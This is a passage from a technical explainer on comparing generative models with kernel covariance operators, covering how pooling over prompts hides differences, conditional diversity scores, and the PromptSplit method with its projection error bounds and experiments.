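             0   1  −1   0
Λ = (1/4) ·  1   0   0  −1
            −1   0   0   1
             0  −1   1   0
```

The eigenvalues are 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. The eigenvector for 0.5 is proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1) and separates cats from dogs. The one for −0.5 is proportional to (1, −1, 1, −1) and separates black from white.

For large datasets, SPEC uses random Fourier features, as FINC does, and its computation grows linearly with n. This method needed 6,000 random vectors on MS-COCO. To give the two kernels a comparable scale, Jalali and colleagues choose the bandwidths so that the top eigenvalues differ by less than 0.01. Two very small bandwidths would also meet this condition, so it does not determine the resolution.

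One experiment used images from ten ImageNet classes with text labels written across them. CLIP grouped the images by the written words, and DINOv2 grouped them by what the pictures showed. On photographs of dogs, DINOv2 grouped by breed and CLIP mostly by posture. So if two image models generate the same mix of breeds but one generates more standing dogs, a comparison using CLIP is more likely to find the difference than one using DINOv2.

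Text embeddings differ in similar ways. On 10,000 sentences from GPT-4o about people at work, CLIP's text encoder grouped the sentences by the objects mentioned, such as cameras, while RoBERTa, a language model trained on text alone, grouped them by profession and gender. One of RoBERTa's groups consisted of sentences about female firefighters and female carpenters. A comparison using CLIP could easily miss a difference in how two language models assign genders to professions. Running SPEC on the two language models' pooled outputs before comparing them would reveal how the groups depend on the embedding.

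## What pooling over prompts hides

If both models receive prompt t with frequency π(t), a prompt-free method compares only the pooled distributions

P(x) = Σ_t π(t)P(x | t) and Q(x) = Σ_t π(t)Q(x | t).

Covariance operators are averages over outputs, so they combine in the same way. If C_P(t) is the covariance operator of the test model's outputs for prompt t, the pooled operator is C_P = Σ_t π(t)C_P(t).

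### The swap example

The case against relying on pooled outputs has three premises:

1. A prompt-free statistic depends only on the two pooled distributions, or on samples from them.
2. If two models have the same output distribution for every prompt and receive the same mix of prompts, their pooled distributions are equal.
3. Two models can have equal pooled distributions and still respond differently to individual prompts.

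The first two premises imply that a pooled difference, when both models receive the same prompts, proves that the models respond differently to at least one prompt. The first and third imply that finding no pooled difference does not prove that they respond alike. The second premise follows from the formulas above, and one example is enough to prove the third.

Take two equally frequent prompts, "nurse" and "judge". Model A always shows a woman for "nurse" and a man for "judge", while model B does the reverse. The images are plain portraits that give no hint of the occupation. For simplicity, let every woman be the same image w and every man the same image m. The pooled operators are

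C_A = ½φ(w)φ(w)ᵀ + ½φ(m)φ(m)ᵀ
C_B = ½φ(m)φ(m)ᵀ + ½φ(w)φ(w)ᵀ

Suppose two models have the same output distribution when pooled over prompts, but never produce the same image for the same prompt. For every kernel and embedding model, the MMD, the Fréchet distance, the KEN score and all eigenvalues of C_A − C_B are zero, and a larger sample would not help. With η > 1, the difference operator C_A − ηC_B equals (1 − η)C_A, which has no positive eigenvalues. The joint operators of PromptSplit and the conditional distances can detect the difference between the models because they take the prompts into account.

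The example depends on the plain portraits. If the nurses wore scrubs and the judges wore robes, model A would produce women in scrubs and men in robes, and model B men in scrubs and women in robes. A prompt-free method could then find the difference. Let c be the kernel value between two portraits that differ only in clothing, g the value between two that differ only in gender, and cg the value when both differ. The squared norm of the difference operator is then

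‖C_A − C_B‖² = (1 − c²)(1 − g²).

When g = 0, this value is 1 if the kernel fully separates the clothes, 0.0975 if c = 0.95, and 0 if the kernel ignores the clothes. Pooling is therefore most dangerous when outputs reveal little about their prompts, as with yes-or-no answers from a language model.

### Differences that cancel in part

Write D_t = C_P(t) − C_Q(t) for the difference on one prompt and D for the pooled difference, which is the average of the D_t weighted by π(t). Then

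Σ_t π(t)‖D_t‖² = ‖D‖² + Σ_t π(t)‖D_t − D‖².

The left side is the squared difference for each prompt, averaged over prompts. A pooled comparison measures only ‖D‖². The last term measures how much the difference varies from prompt to prompt, and pooling removes it. In the swap example, with a kernel value of 0 between the two portraits, the equation becomes 2 = 0 + 2.

Suppose now that the models differ less sharply:

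| | "nurse" | "judge" | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, test model | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Women, reference model | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Difference in percentage points | +30 | −20 | +5 |

The pooled operator has eigenvalues ±0.05, which contribute only 0.005 of the total squared difference of 0.13. Pooling hides the other 0.125, or 96%. The pooled difference also suggests that the test model shows slightly more women, which is false for judges. If "judge" made up three quarters of the prompts, the pooled difference would be −7.5 points, suggesting that the test model shows fewer women.

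Pooling can also make a difference too small to notice, even when nothing cancels. If two models differ completely on one prompt in 1,000 and agree on the rest, the pooled eigenvalues are only ±0.001.

### Identical models with different prompts

Pooling can also make identical models look different. Suppose two services both run model A, but "nurse" makes up 70% of the prompts at the first and 30% at the second. Women then make up 70% of the pooled outputs at the first service and 30% at the second. The difference operator has eigenvalues ±0.4, and any reasonable test will reject equality with a moderate sample.

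Pooling can reverse the direction of a real difference when the two models receive prompts in different proportions. Suppose the test model shows women for 90% of "nurse" prompts and 20% of "judge" prompts, and the reference model for 80% and 10%. If 30% of the test model's prompts are "nurse" and the rest "judge", while the reference model gets 70% "nurse", the pooled share of women is 41% for the test model and 59% for the reference model. The test model shows more women for both prompts but fewer overall, which is an instance of Simpson's paradox.

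The remedy is to send both models the same prompts. If prompts recur in existing logs, one can instead reweight the outputs to the same mix of prompts. The prompt distributions still need to match when the analysis includes the prompts, and Lotfian and colleagues assume that they do.

### When pooling is the right choice

Some questions are about the pooled distribution. For example, a picture library may want to know whether switching models will change the overall share of women in its images. It should pool over the prompts its customers send. If customers write different prompts for the new model, that change is part of the effect of switching, and the library should not correct for it. Pooling is also the only option for models that take no prompt, such as the face generators trained on FFHQ.

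### Variety from prompts and variety from the model

Diversity scores computed on pooled outputs have the same problem, even for a single model. If a third model, C, shows a woman or a man with equal probability for either prompt, the Vendi score (the effective number of modes) is 2 for A, B and C. But all the variety in A's and B's outputs comes from the prompts, while all of C's comes from the model.

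*Conditional Vendi Score* separates the two sources with a second kernel matrix, K_T, for the prompts. The elementwise product K_X ⊙ K_T is the matrix of the joint kernel, in which two samples are similar only if both their prompts and their outputs are. With H for the von Neumann entropy,

conditional Vendi = exp(H(K_X ⊙ K_T/n) − H(K_T/n)).

The paper defines a second score, information Vendi, from the mutual information between prompts and outputs. The ordinary Vendi score is the product of the two. With ideal kernels, the values are:

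| Model | Vendi | Conditional Vendi | Information Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The conditional score distinguishes A from C but not from B, because it measures how much each model's outputs vary for a given prompt, not what they contain.

When the prompts form tight, well-separated groups, the conditional score is approximately the weighted geometric mean of the Vendi scores within the groups. The paper proves this for a truncated version of the score. As with outputs, the kernel's bandwidth determines what counts as a group. A very large bandwidth makes the conditional score equal to the ordinary one, while a very small bandwidth makes it 1 whatever the model produces, if every prompt is different. The paper's appendix says that a very large bandwidth reduces the score to an average over individual prompts, but with a Gaussian kernel, a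 very small bandwidth does this.

In one experiment, the image model Stable Diffusion XL drew ten kinds of animal. As the researchers included more kinds, the Vendi score rose whether or not the prompts named the animal. Conditional Vendi rose clearly for prompts such as "An animal is drinking from a river" but only slightly when the prompt named a wolf. Another image model, PixArt-α, scored 82.81 on prompts about dogs and 21.29 on prompts about airplanes. For 20,000 short stories from the language model Llama 2, the score rose from 45.38 to 49.60 as the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, increased from 0.4 to 1.3.

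The score needs many samples. On MS-COCO captions and images, the full version was still changing at 25,000 samples. The truncated version, which keeps the 10,000 largest eigenvalues and spreads the remaining weight evenly over them, levelled off by 15,000. But truncation changes nothing up to 10,000 samples, so it may largely be what causes the levelling-off. A variant based on the RKE score needs no eigenvalues. It equals ‖K_T‖²/‖K_X ⊙ K_T‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, and its error shrinks like 1/√n for n samples.

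### Removing what the prompt predicts

Ospanov, Jalali and Farnia (2024), in *Scendi Score*, separate the two sources of variety by regression. They find the linear map that best predicts an image's feature vector from that of its prompt. With C_X and C_T for the image and prompt operators, C_XT for the average of φ(x)φ(t)ᵀ and C_TX for its transpose, the image operator splits into

C_X = (C_X − C_XT C_T⁻¹ C_TX) + C_XT C_T⁻¹ C_TX.

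The second term is the operator of the predictions. The term in brackets, called the Schur complement, is the operator of the residuals, and it represents the variety that the prompts do not explain. With λᵢ for its eigenvalues and S for their sum,

Scendi = exp(Σᵢ λᵢ log(S/λᵢ)).

The exponent has the same form as the KEN score and the same weakness. Model C's residuals all lie along the direction that contrasts women with men, so the only nonzero eigenvalue is ½ = S and the Scendi score is exp(0) = 1. Model A has no residuals and also scores 1. Scendi therefore gives the same score to a model that chooses at random between two kinds of output and a model that never varies. Real images have residuals in many directions, so the failure is less complete in practice.

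Ospanov and colleagues tested the score on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple solids. They paired each image with one prompt that named the shape ("1 red cylinder") and one that did not ("1 red object"):

| Score | 1 shape | 2 shapes | 3 shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi | 5.93 | 7.03 | 9.46 |
| Scendi, shape in the prompt | 2.94 | 2.95 | 2.96 |
| Scendi, shape not in the prompt | 2.53 | 2.96 | 3.70 |

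Scendi rises with the number of shapes only when the prompts don't name them, as it should. In the first column, every image has the same shape, so naming it adds no information, yet doing so raises the score from 2.53 to 2.94. Ospanov and colleagues found a similar rise for a fixed set of images of young male doctors when the prompts specified age and gender. They argue that the score then reflects other features, such as backgrounds. Ordinary conditional entropy never rises when one conditions on more information, but Scendi can rise when prompts add detail, so comparing its scores between differently worded prompts is risky.

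The regression also needs many more samples than prompt features. If every prompt is different and there are more features than samples, the regression can usually fit every image exactly, leaving no residuals.

The residuals can show what kind of variety the model adds. For DALL-E 3 images of animals eating fruit, the leading clusters mixed animals and fruits. After the researchers removed the part that could be predicted from the fruit, the clusters corresponded to animals.

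### How much varies between prompts, models and repeated samples

If each output receives a numerical score, ordinary variances can replace the kernel entropies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the law of total variance to the difference in score between two models on the same questions. This splits the variance into two parts, the variance of the expected difference across questions and the noise from sampling the models. The first part is analogous to the term that pooling removes from the operators.

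Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, estimated such shares for 12 language models. They gave each model ten versions of a request for creative uses of a plastic bottle and collected 100 responses per version, or 12,000 in total. An automated system scored the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas in each response. They modelled the score of response r from model m to prompt p as

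Y_mpr = μ + α_m + β_p + (αβ)_mp + ε_mpr.

Here α_m is the model's effect, β_p the prompt's effect, (αβ)_mp their interaction and ε_mpr the variation between repeated responses. The shares of the variance were:

| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeated sampling | 10.56% | 33.70% |

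Averaging over many prompts keeps the model's effect but removes the interaction between model and prompt. In the swap example, if a woman scores 1 and a man 0, both models and both prompts average ½, and the interaction accounts for all the variance. In this study, it accounts for 12.07/(40.94 + 12.07), or 23%, of the average squared difference in expected originality between two models on the same prompt, and 17% for the number of ideas. An average over prompts would therefore preserve most of the difference between typical models in this study, but this doesn't hold for every model. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second in originality on every prompt, while Grok 4.1 ranked first when told that it was the most creative person on the planet and as low as 11th on other prompts.

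These shares may not hold for other prompts, because the ten versions all make the same request and prompts on different subjects could produce a larger interaction. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates the effect of a question from that of its wording, which this design cannot do. The reported 95% interval for the prompt share, 35.82% to 37.14%, leaves out the uncertainty from using only ten prompts, because it comes from resampling responses within each pair of model and prompt. Haase and colleagues also ran the models at their providers' default settings, so the model share includes the effects of temperature and system prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that more samples cannot average out such fixed choices. Researchers have to vary them or report how the results depend on them.

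### The cost of a separate comparison for every prompt

The simplest way to avoid pooling is to compare the models separately on each prompt. Lotfian and colleagues call this a naive workaround because it needs many outputs per prompt.

Suppose that for a given prompt one model shows women 60% of the time and the other 50%. With an ideal kernel, the MMD test amounts to comparing two proportions. At the 5% level, it needs about 385 outputs from each model for a power of 80%. Testing 1,000 prompts separately would therefore take about 385,000 outputs from each model. If all prompts shifted in the same direction by the same amount, a pooled test would need about 385 outputs from each model across all prompts.

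Testing each of the 1,000 prompts at the 5% level would also produce about 50 false alarms if the models were identical. The Bonferroni correction keeps the probability of any false alarm to at most 5% by testing each prompt at 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. This triples the number of outputs needed to about 1,175 per prompt from each model, or 1.2 million per model in total. Each permutation test also needs at least 19,999 random permutations, because with fewer its p-value cannot fall to 0.00005.

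Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged prompts, requires fewer outputs. If 100 of the 1,000 prompts have the 10-point difference and the others have none, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% needs about 670 outputs per prompt from each model for the same power. Large differences take far fewer outputs to find. If the models never give the same output, as in the swap example, nine outputs from each model are enough to reject even with the Bonferroni correction.

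These figures apply only to detecting a difference. Describing the difference requires a sample that includes the rarer outputs, and Haase and colleagues recommend at least 50 responses per prompt to capture the spread and the exceptional cases.

Testing each prompt separately also makes no use of the similarity between prompts. The two models' outputs may differ in the same small way for "a nurse at work" and "a hospital nurse", but neither test can detect the difference alone. In logs of real use, many prompts occur only once and so cannot be tested separately. Grouping prompts by subject requires fewer tests but pools the outputs within each group, and a group called "occupations" would again hide the swap between nurses and judges.

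## Joint prompt and output operators: PromptSplit

PromptSplit, a method by Lotfian and colleagues, treats a prompt and its output as a single item and compares the covariance operators of these pairs. A woman shown for "nurse" and a woman shown for "judge" then count as different items, whereas pooling the prompts would hide this difference. The method still combines evidence from similar prompts, so it does not need repeated outputs for each prompt, as testing each one separately would.

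### One feature vector for a prompt and its output

Let φ_T be a feature map for prompts, with kernel k_T, and φ_X a feature map for outputs, with kernel k_X. The joint feature vector is their tensor product,

φ_⊗(t, x) = φ_T(t) ⊗ φ_X(x),

which lists every product of a coordinate of φ_T(t) with a coordinate of φ_X(x). For example, (1, 2) ⊗ (3, 4) = (3, 4, 6, 8). The inner product of two such vectors splits into two factors:

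⟨φ_⊗(t, x), φ_⊗(t′, x′)⟩ = k_T(t, t′)·k_X(x, x′).

The right side is the joint kernel, which *Conditional Vendi Score* also uses. Two prompt-output pairs with a prompt similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.8 have a joint similarity of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If both kernels are Gaussian, with bandwidths σ_T and σ_X, the joint kernel is a Gaussian kernel on the concatenated vector (t/σ_T, x/σ_X), so results about Gaussian kernels also apply to pairs.

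### The difference operator for pairs

PromptSplit subtracts the covariance operators of the joint features:

Λ = E[φ_⊗(T, X)φ_⊗(T, X)ᵀ] − η·E[φ_⊗(T′, Y)φ_⊗(T′, Y)ᵀ].

Here (T, X) is a random prompt paired with the test model's output, and (T′, Y) is a random prompt paired with the reference model's output. This operator is the difference operator of Zhang and colleagues, applied to prompt-output pairs instead of outputs alone.

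Take the earlier example in which the test model shows women for 90% of "nurse" prompts and 30% of "judge" prompts, and the reference model for 60% and 50%. The two prompts are equally frequent. If the kernels give 0 to different prompts and to different portraits, each pair has its own coordinate and Λ is diagonal. With η = 1 its eigenvalues are the differences in the last column:

| Pair | Test model | Reference model | Difference |
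|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse", woman | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| "nurse", man | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| "judge", woman | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| "judge", man | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The positive eigenvalues correctly correspond to female nurses and male judges, which the test model generates more often. The pooled operator had only one positive eigenvalue, 0.05, for women. η again sets a threshold on the ratio of frequencies. The eigenvalue for male judges falls to zero at η = 1.4 and the one for female nurses at η = 1.5.

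### Why the prompts must match

Suppose that the test model receives prompt t with frequency π_P(t) and the reference model with frequency π_Q(t). The difference operator is then

Λ = Σ_t φ_T(t)φ_T(t)ᵀ ⊗ (π_P(t)C_P(t) − ηπ_Q(t)C_Q(t)),

where C_P(t) and C_Q(t) are the operators of the two models' outputs for prompt t. If both models receive the same mix of prompts, the term in brackets becomes π(t)(C_P(t) − ηC_Q(t)). It then depends on how the models respond to t, and the frequency of t is only a weight. If the mixes differ, Λ can be nonzero even for identical models. In the earlier case of two services that both run model A but receive different shares of "nurse" prompts, the joint operator has eigenvalues ±0.4, exactly as the pooled operator does. Adding the prompts to the analysis does not correct for a difference in the prompts.

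Both models should receive the same list of prompts, not just prompts from the same source. If we instead draw 1,000 prompts independently for each model, and each prompt is "nurse" with probability one half, the two shares of "nurse" prompts typically differ by about 2 percentage points. That difference alone produces an eigenvalue of about 0.02, even when both models are copies of model A.

*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* imposes the same condition when fitting weights to m candidate responses for each of N prompts. It requires the weights for each prompt to sum to 1/N. This keeps the covariance operator of the prompts fixed, so the weights can change only the distribution of responses given the prompt.

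### Computing the modes and tracing them to prompts

The joint features have too many coordinates to write out, but kernel values between samples again suffice. Take n pairs (tᵢ, xᵢ) from the test model and m pairs (t′ⱼ, yⱼ) from the reference model. Let K_TT, K_T′T′ and K_TT′ hold the kernel values within and between the two lists of prompts, and K_XX, K_YY and K_XY those for the outputs, this time without any division by the sample size. With ⊙ for the elementwise product, the nonzero eigenvalues of the estimated Λ are those of

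```
     (1/n)·K_TT ⊙ K_XX               (1/√(nm))·K_TT′ ⊙ K_XY

    −(η/√(nm))·(K_TT′ ⊙ K_XY)ᵀ      −(η/m)·K_T′T′ ⊙ K_YY
```

This is the block matrix from the prompt-free method, with every output similarity multiplied by the matching prompt similarity. The elementwise product of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite, so the earlier Cholesky procedure still works.

Each eigenvector u of the block matrix gives an eigenvector of Λ:

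v = (1/√n) Σᵢ uᵢφ_⊗(tᵢ, xᵢ) + (1/√m) Σⱼ u₍ₙ₊ⱼ₎φ_⊗(t′ⱼ, yⱼ).

An early version of the paper omits the factors 1/√n and 1/√m, which makes no difference when both samples have the same size. The score of any pair is s(t, x) = ⟨v, φ_⊗(t, x)⟩, a weighted sum of its joint kernel values with the samples. Once the sign of v is chosen so that most test pairs score above zero, the highest-scoring test pairs best represent the mode. They show which prompts the models differ on and what the test model produces for them. Lotfian and colleagues call the results "soft modes" because a pair can score highly on several eigenvectors.

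The eigenvalue also splits exactly into contributions from the individual prompts. If v has length 1,

λ = (1/n) Σᵢ s(tᵢ, xᵢ)² − (η/m) Σⱼ s(t′ⱼ, yⱼ)².

Adding up the terms that belong to one prompt gives that prompt's contribution to the eigenvalue. In the example above, the mode with eigenvalue 0.15 gets 0.45 − 0.30 from "nurse" and nothing from "judge". Adding up terms by prompt is more reliable than reading the prompts of the highest-ranked pairs, because a pair can score highly even if both models produce it often.

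### The swap example with similar prompts

In the swap example, let ρ be the kernel value between the two prompts, and let the kernel value between the portraits be 0. Order the pairs as (nurse, woman) and (judge, man) from model A, then (nurse, man) and (judge, woman) from model B. With η = 1 the block matrix is

```
         1    0    0    ρ
         0    1    ρ    0
½  ·
         0   −ρ   −1    0
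        −ρ    0    0   −1
```

The first row and column interact only with the fourth, and the second only with the third. The matrix therefore separates into two copies of the same 2 × 2 problem,

```
½  ·     1    ρ
        −ρ   −1
```

whose trace is 0 and whose determinant is −¼(1 − ρ²). The eigenvalues of Λ are therefore

λ = ±½√(1 − ρ²), each occurring twice.

The eigenvalues are ±0.5 at ρ = 0, ±0.218 at ρ = 0.9 and zero at ρ = 1. One copy contains the two pairs with a woman, so its eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue represents women that model A shows for "nurse" and model B shows for "judge". At ρ = 0.9, "nurse" contributes 0.359 to that eigenvalue and "judge" contributes −0.141. The other copy does the same for men. Because the two positive eigenvalues are equal, software may return a mixture of the two modes.

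With a Gaussian kernel, ρ depends on the ratio of the bandwidth σ_T to the distance between the two prompt embeddings. In the table, this distance is 1. The last column is for the two earlier models, one with 90% and 30% women and the other with 60% and 50%.

| σ_T | ρ | Positive eigenvalues, swap | Positive eigenvalues, partial difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.150, 0.100 |
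| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.433, 0.433 | 0.134, 0.084 |
| 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.218, 0.218 | 0.084, 0.034 |
| 7.1 | 0.99 | 0.071, 0.071 | 0.055, 0.005 |
| very large | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.050, 0 |

As the bandwidth grows, both cases approach the pooled result. The swap disappears, and the partial difference shrinks to the misleading 0.05 for women in general.

### The prompt bandwidth

The same transition occurs with any number of prompts. Write D_t = C_P(t) − C_Q(t) for the difference on prompt t, as before. For matched prompts and η = 1,

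‖Λ‖² = Σ_s Σ_t π(s)π(t)·k_T(s, t)²·⟨D_s, D_t⟩.

If k_T is 1 for every pair of prompts, the sum is ‖D‖², the squared norm of the difference between the pooled operators, and opposite differences cancel. If k_T is 0 for every pair of different prompts, only the terms π(t)²‖D_t‖² remain, so nothing cancels. For kernels in between, differences cancel only to the extent that their prompts are similar under k_T.

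With a very small bandwidth, however, no single eigenvalue distinguishes a systematic difference from chance. Suppose that 1,000 differently worded prompts describe nurses and judges in equal numbers, and that models A and B each draw one portrait per prompt. If the kernel treats every wording as different, the swap gives Λ 1,000 positive eigenvalues of 0.001. Two samples from a model that picks the gender at random would give about 500 eigenvalues of the same size, because the two portraits differ on about half of the prompts. If the kernel is instead 1 between prompts about the same occupation and 0 otherwise, the swap gives two eigenvalues of 0.5, while the two random samples give eigenvalues close to zero.

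The prompt kernel thus determines which prompts the comparison pools, and its bandwidth must be wide enough to group paraphrases but narrow enough to separate prompts that differ in ways that matter. Lotfian and colleagues choose bandwidths that keep the gap between the largest eigenvalues below 0.01, following *Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models*, but they do not specify which eigenvalues they compare. Very small bandwidths also satisfy this rule, as they do the similar rule in SPEC, so a comparison should include several values of σ_T.

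### Random projection

The block matrix has n + m rows, so the exact method's computation grows as the cube of n + m, as in the prompt-free method. Working with the joint features directly is no better, because even with a linear kernel, 512-dimensional prompt and output embeddings give 512 × 512 = 262,144 joint coordinates.

PromptSplit therefore projects the joint features onto r random directions without ever forming them. For each direction, one draws a random Gaussian vector a for the prompt features and another, b, for the output features. The projection of the joint vector onto a ⊗ b is

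⟨a ⊗ b, φ_T(t) ⊗ φ_X(x)⟩ = ⟨a, φ_T(t)⟩·⟨b, φ_X(x)⟩,

which takes only two short inner products and one multiplication. Averaged over many directions, the product of two pairs' projections approaches their joint kernel value. The r projections need a scale factor of 1/√r for this. The early version prints a different factor, which would leave the ranking of the modes unchanged but multiply all their eigenvalues by a constant.

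For Gaussian kernels, random Fourier features combine both steps. One draws a frequency vector ω_T for the prompt and ω_X for the output, and uses

cos(ω_T·t + ω_X·x) and sin(ω_T·t + ω_X·x)

as features. These are the ordinary random Fourier features of the joined vector, so adding the prompts does not increase the number of features. The program then averages r × r matrices and finds their eigenvectors, at a cost that Lotfian and colleagues give as proportional to r²·max{n, r}.

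They timed both methods on MS-COCO captions, using one A5000 graphics card. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Pairs per model | Exact | r = 1,000 | r = 2,000 | r = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 43.7 | 88.2 |
| 2,000 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 44.0 | 147.7 |
| 5,000 | 111.9 | 5.4 | 40.3 | 162.8 |
| 10,000 | 902.8 | 7.8 | 64.2 | 158.5 |
| 20,000 | – | 12.0 | 77.4 | 188.6 |
| 30,000 | – | 17.8 | 72.3 | 207.0 |

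At 10,000 pairs per model, the exact method takes 903 seconds and the projection with r = 1,000 takes 8 seconds. But the experiments mostly use r = 3,000, and at 5,000 pairs the projection with that setting is slower than the exact method. The exact method's time grows eightfold from 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, as expected from cubic scaling. The projection's time depends much more on r than on the number of pairs, so it is the only practical choice for 30,000 captions.

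### What is known about the projection error

The abstract of the early version gives an expected error of order 1/r², but its theorem states a slower rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sorted eigenvalues of the exact and projected methods should differ in total by at most

√((8 + 8η²)/r)·(1 + √(2 log(1/δ))).

This bound falls like 1/√r, so quadrupling r halves it, whereas an error of order 1/r² would fall to a sixteenth. For η = 1, r = 3,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.25, which is larger than most eigenvalues of interest. The ICML abstract no longer includes the 1/r² rate and refers only to "a controlled approximation".

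The early version's proof of this theorem also has a gap. It bounds the error in the block matrix and then applies the Hoffman–Wielandt inequality, which holds for symmetric matrices, but the block matrix is not symmetric because its off-diagonal blocks have opposite signs. The inequality can fail badly here. For one pair from each model with joint kernel value k and η = 1, the block matrix has rows (1, k) and (−k, −1) and eigenvalues ±√(1 − k²). If k changes from 1 to 0.98, the matrix changes by only 0.028 in Frobenius norm, but the eigenvalues move from 0 to ±0.2, a change of 0.28 in Euclidean norm.

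The stated bound may still be true, since random Fourier features have especially small errors when k is close to 1. The FINC theorem also holds for the joint Gaussian kernel, but with 30,000 pairs per model and r = 3,000, its bound on the total error is 2.1, which is too large to be useful in practice.

Repeating a comparison with different values of r gives better evidence. On 30,000 pairs each from the image models Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and PixArt-Σ, r = 800 recovered the main modes, but the eigenvalues were smaller and the minor modes were noisier. The order of the modes stabilized at r = 1,500 to 2,000, and the results for r = 3,000 and r = 5,000 were almost identical.

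### Experiments with a known answer

Several experiments built a difference into the data and checked whether PromptSplit found it.

The largest experiment used digits from MNIST and MNIST-M, a version with coloured backgrounds. The 20 prompts asked for each digit from 0 to 9 in grey or in colour, with 1,000 images per prompt. The test set paired the prompts for coloured digits from 5 to 9 with grey images, and the reference set paired the prompts for grey digits from 0 to 4 with coloured images. The two sets therefore differed on ten prompts, and the ten leading modes corresponded to exactly these prompts.

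Another experiment used SDXL to generate cityscapes, forests and mountains, with 1,000 images of each kind in both sets. In the test set, the cityscapes were oil paintings and the forests were pop art, while all other images in both sets were photorealistic. Two eigenvalues stood out, one for each changed style.

For text, the researchers used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to produce both sets of answers, with constraints on what it could answer. For questions about film genres, the test answers favoured horror and the reference answers favoured action. For history questions, the test answers favoured the Peloponnesian War and the reference answers favoured the fall of the Roman Empire. A third group of prompts, about persuading people to buy green products, was meant to produce matching answers. PromptSplit found two dominant modes, horror films and the Peloponnesian War.

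The last of these experiments used artificial data instead of embeddings. Each model had eight Gaussian clusters in 50 dimensions, with 100 points per cluster, and each cluster had its own prompt vector with a single 1 and seven zeros. The operator had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue for each cluster that differed between the models. When all the clusters matched, the eigenvalues were close to zero.

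These results show that PromptSplit finds large differences and traces them to the right prompts, but not that it finds differences that pooling hides, because the pooled outputs differ in all four experiments. Oil paintings, for instance, occur only in the test set. The difference is less obvious for the digits, where the reference set lacks grey images of 0 to 4 and the test set has extra grey images of 5 to 9. For each digit, the test set has more grey images than the reference set, amounting to 5% of all test images. A prompt-free comparison could therefore also find the ten grey digits as modes, but it could not identify which prompts produced them. A harder test would exchange grey and coloured images between the prompts for the same digit, which would leave the pooled images unchanged, as in the swap example.

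### Comparisons of real models

With real models, nobody knows the full answer in advance, but some findings can be checked by counting. Lotfian and colleagues asked the language models Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 to name a celebrity, an American city and a fast modern petrol car. They used 100 wordings of each request and generated 10,000 answers per request from each model. By their counts, Gemma gave one or two answers most of the time, while Llama spread its answers over more names. With Llama as the test model, the three leading modes covered the three requests and consisted of names that Llama gave and Gemma did not. This is stronger evidence than the comparisons below because the modes agree with the counts.

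One experiment compared PixArt-Σ, the test model, with SDXL, the reference, on nine groups of prompts about occupations, using 500 generated images. The researchers report the most disagreement for nurses, differences in age or gender for carpenters and teachers, and only minor differences for judges. They support these findings with sample images and a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the image embeddings. Counting the apparent ages and genders in both models' images would show whether the visible differences are typical.

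The PromptSplit paper also compares SDXL, PixArt-Σ and Kandinsky, another image model, with each other and with the real photographs, using images generated from 30,000 MS-COCO captions. Between SDXL and PixArt-Σ, the leading modes concerned tennis court layout, plate placement and the composition of scenes with ramps. These groups are coherent, but only the displayed images show how the two models differ within them.

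The largest comparison of language models used 20,000 questions from NQ-Open, a collection of factual questions with short answers. With Qwen 3 as the test model and Gemma 3 as the reference, the leading modes were questions about actors and about US presidents. With Gemma 3 as the test model and Llama 3.2 as the reference, the leading modes included questions about who played a film role, who sang a song and who holds a sports record. For example, Gemma answered that Javier Bardem played Bane in *The Dark Knight Rises*, while Llama correctly answered Tom Hardy.

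The displayed answers also show that modes misclassify some questions. In the comparison of Llama 3.2 with the collection's own answers, one of the leading modes included the question of who plays Black Widow in *Iron Man 2*, although both answers were Scarlett Johansson. In the comparison of Gemma and Llama, a group with a small eigenvalue, shown as an example of agreement, included a question about a soap opera. Gemma answered Michael Bolton, and Llama answered that it was not sure.

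Differences in wording also complicate these results. Gemma answered a question about the Premier League's top scorer with "Erling Haaland", while Llama gave "Alan Shearer (260)". An embedding may reflect the number in brackets as well as the name, and Lotfian and colleagues list phrasing among the possible causes of a mode. Conversely, if the prompt kernel treats all questions about film roles as nearly the same, two models that give the same names in answer to different questions can look alike, as in the swap example but within a single group of prompts.

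PromptSplit tests how many pairs a stable result needs by repeating the comparison of SDXL and PixArt-Σ with 5,000 to 90,000 pairs per model. The main modes already appeared with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, and their order was stable at 30,000. Larger samples changed little, but they reused the same 30,000 captions, so they don't show how stable the modes would be with new prompts. A stable mode also may not reflect a real difference in content, since a quirk of the embedding model would appear in every run.

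### Steering a diffusion model with the operator

Lotfian and colleagues also use the size of Λ to correct a diffusion model's output without further training. At each denoising step, they compute ‖Λ‖² between the partly generated images and a set of reference images with prompts, and move the generated images in the direction that reduces it. A second term reduces the squared norm of the generated pairs' own covariance operator, which discourages similar images for similar prompts. The RKE score is based on this norm, and a smaller norm means more diverse samples.

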